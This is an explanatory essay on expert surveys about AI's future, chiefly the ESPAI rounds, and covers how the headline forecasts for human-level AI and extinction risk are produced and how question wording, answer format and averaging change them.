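# How Much Weight Expert Surveys on the Future of AI Deserve

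## What the surveys ask and how a headline number is produced

Expert surveys on the future of AI ask AI researchers, and sometimes other specialists, to estimate when machines will reach certain abilities and how that will affect people. By far the most widely quoted results are a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 and a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. Newspapers and policy documents often cite these figures without the questions that produced them. Both figures summarize guesses, and a survey of the same profession in the same month could have produced different ones if it had invited different people, worded the questions differently, asked for answers in another form or averaged them another way.

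Both figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents are researchers who recently published at leading AI venues, and the questions have stayed nearly the same, so the rounds can be compared. The October 2023 round seems to be the latest with published results, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists the 2024 results as "coming soon".

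Before ESPAI, the usual reference was a survey from 2012–13, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025) compares the forecast years from the three published ESPAI rounds.

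| Survey | Date | Who received it | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Attendees of AI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, highly cited AI authors | 170 | 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 (259 on this question) | 2061 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at the same two conferences | 738 (461 on this question) | 2060 |
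| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | The 2022 authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (1,714 on this question) | 2047 |

The top row is not directly comparable with the others. Müller and Bostrom took the median of their respondents' dates, while ESPAI's analysts averaged curves, and the two projects defined human-level AI differently.

The answers in all four rows are also old. The most recent date from the autumn of 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch. Press coverage can obscure their age. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented the survey as that month's news when the journal version came out, two years after the respondents had answered. More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 to question the same panel repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update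 Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which includes new forecasts for artificial general intelligence. Other polls of researchers ask about preferences, which cannot be checked against later events the way a forecast such as "50% by 2047" can. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described one in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

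### One respondent, from invitation to headline

In the summer and autumn of 2023, AI Impacts gathered about 21,800 names from papers published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In October, the researchers received an announcement, then an invitation, then several reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk or extinction. AI Impacts kept it vague so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would have little reason to opt in or out because of them. This only partly hid the subject, since the email linked to earlier rounds and carried some of the organisers' names and affiliations. The invitation offered $50 for a task that took a median of about 16 minutes. Fifteen percent of those with a working address accepted.

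Software then assigns the respondent her questions at random. It picks one of two forms for all her questions about timing, and uses the same form throughout to avoid confusing her. In the fixed-probabilities form, she sees a probability and gives the number of years until the event reaches it. In the fixed-years form, she sees a number of years and gives a probability. The software separately picks which of two descriptions of human-level AI she gets. She also gets four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and one of three versions of a question about extinction.

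Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, so most questions reach between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts. An average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so a small number of answers mostly reflects how few people were asked, not refusals to answer. Random assignment keeps the survey short and also helps show the effect of wording. Two groups that differ only by chance should give similar answers to the same question, so when one wording produces later dates than another, the wording is the likely cause.

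A respondent who draws the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is told that it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". She is asked to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage, as with serving on a jury. She is also told, "Think feasibility, not adoption", and asked to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full text of the question.

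The phrase "every task" in the definition sets a very high bar, because HLMI has not arrived if people remain better or cheaper at even one kind of work. "Feasibility, not adoption" means that HLMI could exist while most employers still had human staff, so a forecast of when HLMI will arrive doesn't predict when mass unemployment will. The assumption about science makes the forecast conditional. A researcher who thinks a war or a collapse of funding might halt AI research has to set that possibility aside, so her unconditional probability for HLMI by 2047 would be lower than the one she enters.

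Other respondents were randomly assigned to answer about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is the point at which all occupations are fully automatable, whether or not they have actually been automated. Before giving dates for FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become fully automatable, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. The headline year for FAOL is 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI.

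Back in the HLMI branch, she has the fixed-probabilities form. How many years until a 10% chance of HLMI? Until 50%? Until 90%? Say she writes 5, 20 and 60. Those are her three probability–year pairs: 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043, 90% by 2083. A colleague with the fixed-years form would instead have given probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (Most other items in that form used 50 years as the last horizon. The 40 was a slip in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

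The analysts first clean the data. They throw out answers in which the probability falls over time, since an event cannot be less likely to have happened by 2060 than by 2040. They convert "2033" to ten years when a respondent has entered a date instead of a number of years, and they convert "never" to 100 million years.

Next they draw a curve through her three points. For every future year the curve gives a probability that HLMI has arrived by then, starting at zero and climbing towards 100%. The shape comes from a standard family, the gamma distribution, and it supplies her with opinions about years she never mentioned. The analysts do this for each of the 1,714 usable answers, pooling both forms of the question, and then average the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$'s curve gives for HLMI by year $t$, the combined forecast is

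$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t), \qquad n = 1714,$$

and the headline is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches one half. In 2023 that year was 2047. The same curve passes 10% in 2027.

Suppose three respondents' probability curves for HLMI stand at 70%, 70% and 10% in 2047. The average is 50%, so the headline is "50% by 2047". Yet nobody gave 50% for that year, and two of the three think HLMI will more likely than not exist by then. The median of the respondents' own 50% dates would fall before 2047. Writers on the subject mix up these two quantities. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 2047 result as a "median estimate", although it comes from a mean of curves.

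### The terms in which the results come

A probability for a one-off event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, is a degree of confidence, because the event can't be repeated to count how often it happens. A researcher who says 50% means that she would be as willing to bet on it as against it.

Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 15.6%, and most of it comes from the 60% answer. Lopsided answers like these are normal for questions about catastrophe. In ESPAI 2023, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI, with human extinction given as the example, was 5% and the mean was 9%, and a newspaper could report either number as what researchers think.

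The interquartile range, here 2% to 10%, spans the middle half of the answers. It shows how much people disagree, which the median alone does not. Readers can easily confuse it with the confidence interval, the band that survey charts often show around an average. That band narrows as more people answer, whether or not they agree. Grace and colleagues warn that the band around their 2023 curve is thinner than the 2022 one because the sample was larger, and that respondents' views had not converged.

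A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she rates at 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. The headline number is a single forecast, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and it is compatible with either outcome. Evidence about its quality therefore has to come from other questions that the same people, or people like them, have answered.

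### Where error can enter

One source of error is who answers. ESPAI invites authors who published at particular venues, and a minority of them reply. The result can shift if those who reply expect HLMI sooner than those who don't, or if authors at these venues differ from other people with relevant knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Others worry that researchers alarmed about AI are more likely to respond. These biases may not shift the result in the same direction.

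High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) sound like nearly the same achievement, yet respondents date them decades apart. Grace and colleagues conclude from such results that if a seemingly unimportant change of wording moves the answers a long way, even the average answer to any one version is a poor guide to the truth.

The headline number also depends on how the answers are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates the two steps between the raw answers and the published curve, fitting and aggregation, and notes that both require judgement. Even minor choices can change the result. AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's headline year as 2059, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, gave it as 2060 because of small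 changes to the code and data cleaning. The one-year difference is negligible, but it arose without any respondent changing an answer.

Better survey practice can reduce all of these errors. But even if every AI researcher replied, the wording misled no one and everybody accepted the method of averaging, the survey would show exactly what AI researchers believe, and they could still be wrong. It is an open question whether experts can foresee the future of AI. Predicting what neural networks will do in twenty years is a different skill from training one, and it depends on money, politics and chip supply as well as on research. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and cite earlier work in which subject specialists forecast badly. They also note that the answers differ so widely that most of them must be far from correct. The average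 of many bad guesses can still be good, as happens when a crowd estimates the weight of an ox, but only if the errors mostly cancel. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole profession shares.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they came closer than superforecasters or the general public. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast that runs to 2047, and underestimating progress over that period does not prove that the long-range dates are too late. But it does make it harder to assume that experts are as likely to predict dates that are too early as dates that are too late.

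### What "weight" means

The weight of a survey number is how far it should move someone who already has an estimate. Say a policy analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of HLMI by 2047 and then learns that the survey gives 50%. If the survey deserves no weight, she stays at 20%. If it deserves all the weight, she drops her own view and adopts 50%. In between, a simple rule is

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-w)\times\text{old estimate} + w\times\text{survey figure},$$

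where $w$ runs from 0 to 1. With $w = 0.1$ she moves to 23%, and with $w = 0.5$ to 35%. Nobody can read $w$ off a table, and people rarely work it out explicitly, but anyone who cites a survey to change a reader's mind is assuming some value for it.

The right value depends partly on the reader. An analyst with only a hunch should move further toward the survey's result than one who has spent a year studying trends in computing power. An analyst who formed her view by talking to AI researchers should move less than either, because her 20% already reflects those researchers' opinions and she would be counting them twice.

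The weight a survey deserves also depends on the claim it is used to support. AI Impacts defends its survey chiefly as evidence against the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. For that purpose, the 5% median only needs to describe researchers' opinions roughly correctly, and their forecasting skill hardly matters. Someone who uses the same 5% as the actual chance of extinction, say to compare the cost of a regulation with the lives it might save, also needs the researchers to be right. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis, rather than acting on the exact numbers.

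## Wording experiments on when AI will reach human level

ESPAI randomly assigns respondents different versions of its timing questions, so it also tests how wording affects their answers. In 2023, changing the form of the answer moved the forecast date of human-level AI by 17 years, and asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved it by 69 years.

### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

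In 2023, 875 respondents answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities form and 837 in the fixed-years form. When Grace and colleagues averaged each group's curves separately, the fixed-probabilities average reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years average reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

Both forms ask for points on the same curve. A researcher with settled views who writes "20 years" in the blank for a 50% chance should write "50%" in the blank for 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the first round in 2016, calls the two forms logically equivalent but reports that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. The raw medians show the conflict without any curve fitting. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress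 in AI* (2016) gives the medians for the first round, and Adamczewski gives them for 2023.

| Question | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within 10 and 20 years | Fixed years: chance within the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10% | 30% within 40 years |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30% | 50% within 40 years |
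| FAOL, 2016 | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01% | 3% within 50 years |
| FAOL, 2023 | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2% | 10% within 50 years |

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 2043, twenty years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year gave a median of 30% for 2043, and their median didn't reach 50% until 2063, forty years away. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from five years in one form of the question to ten in the other. Each respondent saw only one form, so the inconsistency is between two groups whose beliefs differ only by chance.

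Wording does not explain most of the disagreement among researchers. Within the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 7 to 50 years. Changing the form of the question shifts that whole range. The form also matters more for some milestones than others. In 2016, both forms produced a 50% chance that truck driving would be automatable within 10 years, but for 20 years one produced 90% and the other 75%. For retail sales staff in 2023, Adamczewski found that the median view in the fixed-years group was "50% by 2043", while about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance before 2043.

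The effect has appeared repeatedly. AI Impacts saw it in early tests on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. The 2018 paper also estimated it by regression, holding region, gender, seniority and citations constant. The fixed-probabilities form had a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of years until HLMI, which makes the predicted wait about 29% shorter, since $e^{-0.34} \approx 0.71$. The result was barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.044).

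Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the comparison in a separate 2019 survey. They set a lower bar for human-level AI, defining it as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Among 289 respondents the coefficient was −0.57. They describe this as 57% shorter, but on a logarithmic scale it means about 43% shorter. They also ask anyone citing the result to mention that it would not survive a correction for testing many predictors at once. Either regression alone would be weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the fixed-years form produced later dates in surveys from 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023. Answers about when AI systems might have subjective experience differ in the same way.

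Nobody has shown which form is more accurate. The 2018 paper notes that forecasting researchers had already documented the difference between the two forms, but it found "no clear guidance" in their work on which to trust. Grace and colleagues still did not know in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question for future research. ESPAI's analysts therefore combine both forms with equal weight, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is better, but there is no evidence that the right answer lies between the two.

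The choice of question form also affects comparisons with older surveys. According to AI Impacts, earlier surveys had asked for the year by which AI would reach human level with a given probability, the form that yields earlier dates. Any difference between ESPAI's pooled date and Müller and Bostrom's therefore partly reflects how the questions were asked.

### Every task against every occupation

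In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2047 and of FAOL (machines being able to do every job) by 2116. There were 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The gap between the two dates was 69 years, compared with 77 in 2016 (2061 and 2138) and 104 in 2022 (2060 and 2164). In the 2016 survey, the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

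The order of the dates is stranger than the size of the gap. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, no occupation should be left over. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents asked about FAOL gave dates decades later than those asked about HLMI. Even single occupations got later dates than HLMI. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of automating the work of an AI researcher was 50 years away, compared with 40 for HLMI. In 2023, the combined forecasts for surgeons and for AI researchers were again later than the one for HLMI.

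Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether this is a framing effect or the two questions mean different things. They point out that the questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation".

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume undisturbed science, so a researcher who fears a disruption could consistently give FAOL a lower probability. But the fear would have to be very strong. Suppose HLMI and FAOL were the same event, and $d$ is the chance of a disruption that rules it out. Then

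$$P(\text{FAOL by year } t) \ge (1-d)\times P(\text{HLMI by year } t \mid \text{no disruption}).$$

In the fixed-years form in 2023, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. For disruption to explain that difference, $d$ must be at least 65%. The medians, 30% and 2%, would require more than 90%. The mean answers for 10 years, 18.3% and 6.0%, require about a two-thirds chance of disruption within a decade. Some respondents may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average AI researcher is.

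Respondents may also have read "automatable" as "automated". Both definitions include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, but "full automation of labor" brings to mind workplaces without workers, and employers can take decades to adopt a technology that already works. Grace and colleagues considered this misreading possible after testing the questions on people. It could account for a good part of the gap, but the published answers cannot show how much.

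They also suggest that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Respondents' own suggestions for the last occupation to be automated count against this. In 2023 the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 suggestions, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. The late date for AI researchers also counts against it, since that job needs little manual skill.

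The order of the questions may also affect the answers. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, FAOL comes at the end of a seven-part block on occupations, after respondents have dated four named occupations and a late one they choose themselves. Their FAOL answers stay close to the date they have just given. In 2016 the median for a 50% chance was 100 years for the late occupation and 90 for FAOL. Between 2022 and 2023 both moved earlier by similar amounts, about 32 and 38 years in the fixed-probabilities form. It looks as though respondents date FAOL by thinking of the hardest job they can name, while those who get the HLMI question have no such job in mind. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the date for automating AI researchers' jobs is already later than the date for HLMI, and respondents give it before they name a last occupation.

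On this evidence, most of the gap is probably a framing effect, and the adoption reading is the main alternative explanation. A more principled objection is that a job may be more than the sum of its tasks. A machine might be able to draft any contract and interview any client but still be unable to run a law practice. Running the practice is arguably a task too, but respondents may not count it as one.

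An experiment could separate these explanations by varying each difference independently. Half the respondents would read "every task" and half "every occupation". Within each group, a random half would first estimate dates for specific examples, and a separately chosen random half would be told to assume that science continues undisturbed. If the experiment drew as many answers as the two questions did in 2023 (2,488), each of the eight versions would get about 311. If the examples cause the delay, forecasts for "every task" should also move decades later when examples come first. If the assumption about science matters, removing it should make HLMI forecasts later.

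To test whether respondents include the delay in adoption in their feasibility dates, a survey could first ask some of them when employers will actually have automated all jobs. They would then have less reason to include it. At the end, each respondent could see the other question and say whether her two dates should differ. Someone who changes her answer was probably responding to the wording, while someone who defends the difference takes the questions to mean different things. The published rounds of ESPAI don't separate the effects of the various differences between the questions.

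Readers currently see mostly the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported either figure. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. He would merge the two questions into a single forecast, partly to stop readers from picking the one they like.

### What psychology offers

Psychologists had studied similar effects long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. Three of their findings could apply here, though none fits the ESPAI answers perfectly.

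Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a number the person has just seen or thought of. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

The same article reports an earlier experiment that closely resembles the ESPAI comparison. One group gave values for quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that they thought the odds were nine to one that the truth lay on a particular side of it. A second group saw those values and stated the odds. They should have answered nine to one, but their median answer was three to one. When Tversky and Kahneman checked the answers against the true values, they found that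 the first group had been too confident and the second too cautious.

If this carried over directly, fixed-years answers would be pulled towards 50%, making them too high for early dates and too low for late ones. The HLMI answers for late dates fit this pattern, with only a 50% chance at 40 years in the fixed-years form and a 90% chance at 50 years in the other. But the fixed-years answers for HLMI are also lower at early dates, so a pull towards 50% cannot be the full explanation.

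Respondents may instead anchor on their own first answer. The fixed-probabilities form starts with the year for a 10% chance, and someone who writes "5" and then adjusts too little will put 50% and 90% too early. The fixed-years form starts with the chance within 10 years, and someone who writes "10%" and then adjusts too little will give probabilities that are too low for 20 and 40 years, which implies later dates. Anchoring would therefore explain why the fixed-years form produces later dates, but not why the groups already differ on their first answers. AI Impacts could test this explanation by reversing the order of the blanks. If respondents are anchoring on their first answer, starting with 90% and with 40 years should shrink or reverse the gap.

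People also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options a question brings to mind. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked for the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Answers leaned towards one half when the wording drew attention to Sunday alone, as if there were two options, and were nearer one seventh when it drew attention to the whole week.

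The fixed-years form for HLMI divides the future into four periods: the first ten years, the next ten, the twenty after that, and everything later, including never. Spreading probability evenly across these periods would give 25%, 50% and 75% at 10, 20 and 40 years. The actual medians in 2023 were 10%, 30% and 50%, and those for FAOL were lower still. A tendency to spread probability evenly would have raised these figures and brought the dates forward. It therefore cannot explain why the fixed-years form gives later dates, and it may even make that effect look smaller than it is.

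Unpacking, or spelling out the parts of an event, is more useful for explaining the gap between tasks and occupations. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that an event seems more likely when a question unpacks it. Their subjects put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When other subjects judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%.

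The FAOL block spells out parts, yet FAOL comes out less likely, because those parts are ways in which full automation could fail to have happened. Surgeons might still be needed, or AI researchers, or whoever the respondent named as last. Each example adds to the apparent chance of "not yet". The HLMI question gives no examples, so nothing prompts the respondent to look for exceptions. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, found that people overrate the chance that all of several events will happen, which would make answers about "every task", and so HLMI dates, too early. But unpacking can also lead people to exaggerate what they have just listed, which would make FAOL dates too late. These findings give good reason to expect a gap between the two answers, but they don't settle which is closer to the truth.

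Some researchers may not have a definite forecast for the wording to distort, although the discussion so far assumes that they all do. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so many of the others may have formed a view while answering. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" because the wording affects the answers so much. He regards this as a philosophical point and combines the answers anyway.

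### The trend and the level

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. This 13-year shift gets the most attention, but it is smaller than either wording effect. In 2023, changing the answer form moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years.

That doesn't make the shift an illusion. The wording stayed the same and each round split respondents evenly between the forms, so a bias present in both years should largely cancel out. Suppose respondents' underlying estimate in year $s$ is $\theta_s$ years, and wording $w$ multiplies it by some factor $c_w$. The survey then records

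$$T_{w,s} = c_w\,\theta_s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{T_{w,2023}}{T_{w,2022}} = \frac{\theta_{2023}}{\theta_{2022}}.$$

The unknown factor cancels in the ratio but remains in $T_{w,2023}$, so a survey can show that researchers' expectations have moved without showing what date they really expect. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads 10% heavy gives the wrong weight but can still show whether a diet is working.

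The 2022 and 2023 results fit this model surprisingly well. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, both drops of about 35% despite the large difference in years. Grace and colleagues also compared only the answers to the fixed-probabilities form, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. Even the fixed-years group in 2023, at 34 years, expected HLMI sooner than the pooled 2022 sample had. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but authors from the original two gave almost the same dates for HLMI as authors from the added venues.

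The model does less well over other periods. From 2016 to 2022 the wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, while the wait for FAOL rose from 122 to 142. Only 97 people answered about FAOL in 2016, so this may be noise. A result from Zhang and colleagues also fits the model poorly. In 2019 they resurveyed 49 people who had answered the HLMI question in 2016. Those who got the fixed-years form had changed their forecasts significantly (p = 0.03), while those who got the fixed-probabilities form had not (p = 0.86). The groups were small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a trend can show up in one form and not in the other.

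The same wording can also mean different things at different times. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and respondents may have understood "high-level machine intelligence" differently afterwards. Their dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds moved earlier by only one year on average, and the dates for 11 of those tasks moved later. Perhaps researchers became much more confident about general ability than about any particular skill. Or perhaps the broad question is less concrete, so their answers to it depend more on the mood of the moment.

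ESPAI provides one other way to estimate a date, without requiring a forecast from respondents. They report how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it has covered in that time. In 2023, extrapolating that pace linearly gave a median of 19 more years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, which gives the earlier date some support. But the support is limited because each estimate covers only one research area, and human-level performance in most areas would not mean that machines could do everything.

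## How wording and answer format change estimates of extinction risk

ESPAI also randomly assigns respondents different wordings of its question about extinction. All three versions in 2023 asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they named different causes or periods. Grace and colleagues report the answers, and the last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

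| What the question named | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 0.63 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 1.01 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 0.87 points |

The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are. Dividing it by the square root of the number of answers gives the standard error, which measures how much a mean typically differs from the true average because of who happened to get the question.

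### A part larger than the whole

If people lose control of an advanced AI system and it kills them all, an AI advance has caused their extinction. The event in the control question is therefore one way for the event in the general question to happen, and it can't be the more likely of the two:

$$P(\text{extinction through loss of control}) \le P(\text{extinction through AI advances}).$$

The median answer to the question about losing control of AI is twice the median for the general question, and the mean is 3.2 percentage points higher. The general question should get the higher answers, because it also covers other ways AI could end humanity, such as helping a terrorist group design a virus.

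Luck is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of the gap between the two means is

$$\sqrt{0.63^2 + 1.01^2} \approx 1.19 \text{ points},$$

so the gap is 2.7 standard errors wide. If the two wordings really produced the same average, a gap that size would turn up less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 round had the same reversal, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%, though only 149 and 162 people answered and the gap was under two standard errors. Weighting the two rounds by their precision gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or three standard errors.

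The distortion is probably larger than 3.2 points, because that figure assumes loss of control is the only way AI could cause extinction. If loss of control accounted for only half the risk, consistent respondents would have given a mean of about 8% for the control question, less than half the actual mean.

One likely reason the control question drew higher estimates is that it describes a route to extinction. Respondents asked only about "future AI advances" have to think of a route themselves, and may not come up with a convincing one. Similarly, in Tversky and Koehler's experiment, listing diseases raised people's estimates of the share of deaths from natural causes. Respondents may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI, and estimated only how likely that would be to cause extinction. If so, the two answers don't conflict, but the 10% is not an estimate of the overall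 chance of extinction.

The 100-year limit should lower the answers, and the mean was 1.8 points lower with it than without it. The standard error of that difference is 1.07 points, so it could easily be noise. Taken at face value, the means imply that almost nine tenths of the risk falls within the next century. That is reasonable if most respondents think AI will either go wrong fairly soon after it becomes very capable or not go wrong at all. They may also have paid little attention to the deadline. Asking the question with a ten-year limit would help distinguish these explanations, since people who ignore deadlines would still answer 5%.

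AI Impacts combines the three results to argue that the median researcher must put the overall risk at 5% or more, because a risk within a century can't exceed the risk for all time, and a risk from one cause can't exceed the risk from all causes. This inference would be sound for a consistent person, but the respondents as a group gave a higher estimate for one cause than for all causes. That makes it awkward to rely on the second rule when interpreting their answers. The median answer to the general question was 5%, which supports the same claim without that rule.

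### Round numbers

People who guess at a probability usually pick a round number, and the summary figures show signs of this. The interquartile ranges for the three questions are 19, 29 and 19.9 points wide, which would fit quartiles of 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20%.

When answers cluster on a few values, the median tends to jump from one value to the next. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three questions. The highest share must be for the control question, the only one with a median of 10%. So the median doubled even though this share rose by no more than about ten percentage points. Medians can also exaggerate differences between groups of researchers. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who did theirs in North America and Europe, but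 the underlying difference may be much less than twofold.

The mean for the general question is 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. The lower half of respondents gave 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean. If the upper quartile is 20%, the next quarter gave between 5% and 20% and contribute at most 5 points. The top quarter must then contribute at least 8.7 points, which means their answers average at least about 35%. A change in how worried these respondents are would move the mean a lot without moving the median.

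Nearly all ESPAI respondents answered a fourth question on the subject in addition to one of the other three. For this question, they assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The probability of the worst outcome should be higher than the answers to the general extinction question, because respondents assume HLMI and the category also includes disasters short of extinction. The median is 5% for both questions, but the mean is 9% for this one and 16.2% for the general one. A lower answer would make sense from a respondent who thought AI was most dangerous before it reached HLMI, but this is not a common view.

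The layout of the question is a better explanation. Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's probability estimates lean towards an even spread over the options they are given. An even spread gives each option 20% when there are five outcomes, and 50% when the question is only whether a single event will happen.

The two layouts also show different trends, so their results could be cited as evidence either that researchers had become less worried or that they hadn't. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the control question fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

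### Percentages against odds

All of these versions ask for a percentage. Changing the form of the answer had a far larger effect in an experiment that grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chances of global disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) introduced the results. In the full report, Karger and colleagues also describe a public survey of 912 college graduates.

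The graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the same risks by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | Ratio |
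|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Such a gap between estimates of extinction risk from AI matters for policy. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% risk corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, which would justify almost any precaution. A risk of 1 in 30 million corresponds to about 270, comparable to the death toll of a bad plane crash.

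The follow-up introduced both odds and examples, and either could have affected the answers. People normally see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where most values lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is "very unlikely but possible" may choose a number near the bottom of that range. Odds of one in a million bring lotteries to mind. The examples prompt people to rank extinction among other rare events. Both medians are slightly longer odds than the example of the newborn president, as if respondents had judged extinction less likely than that and chosen a slightly larger number.

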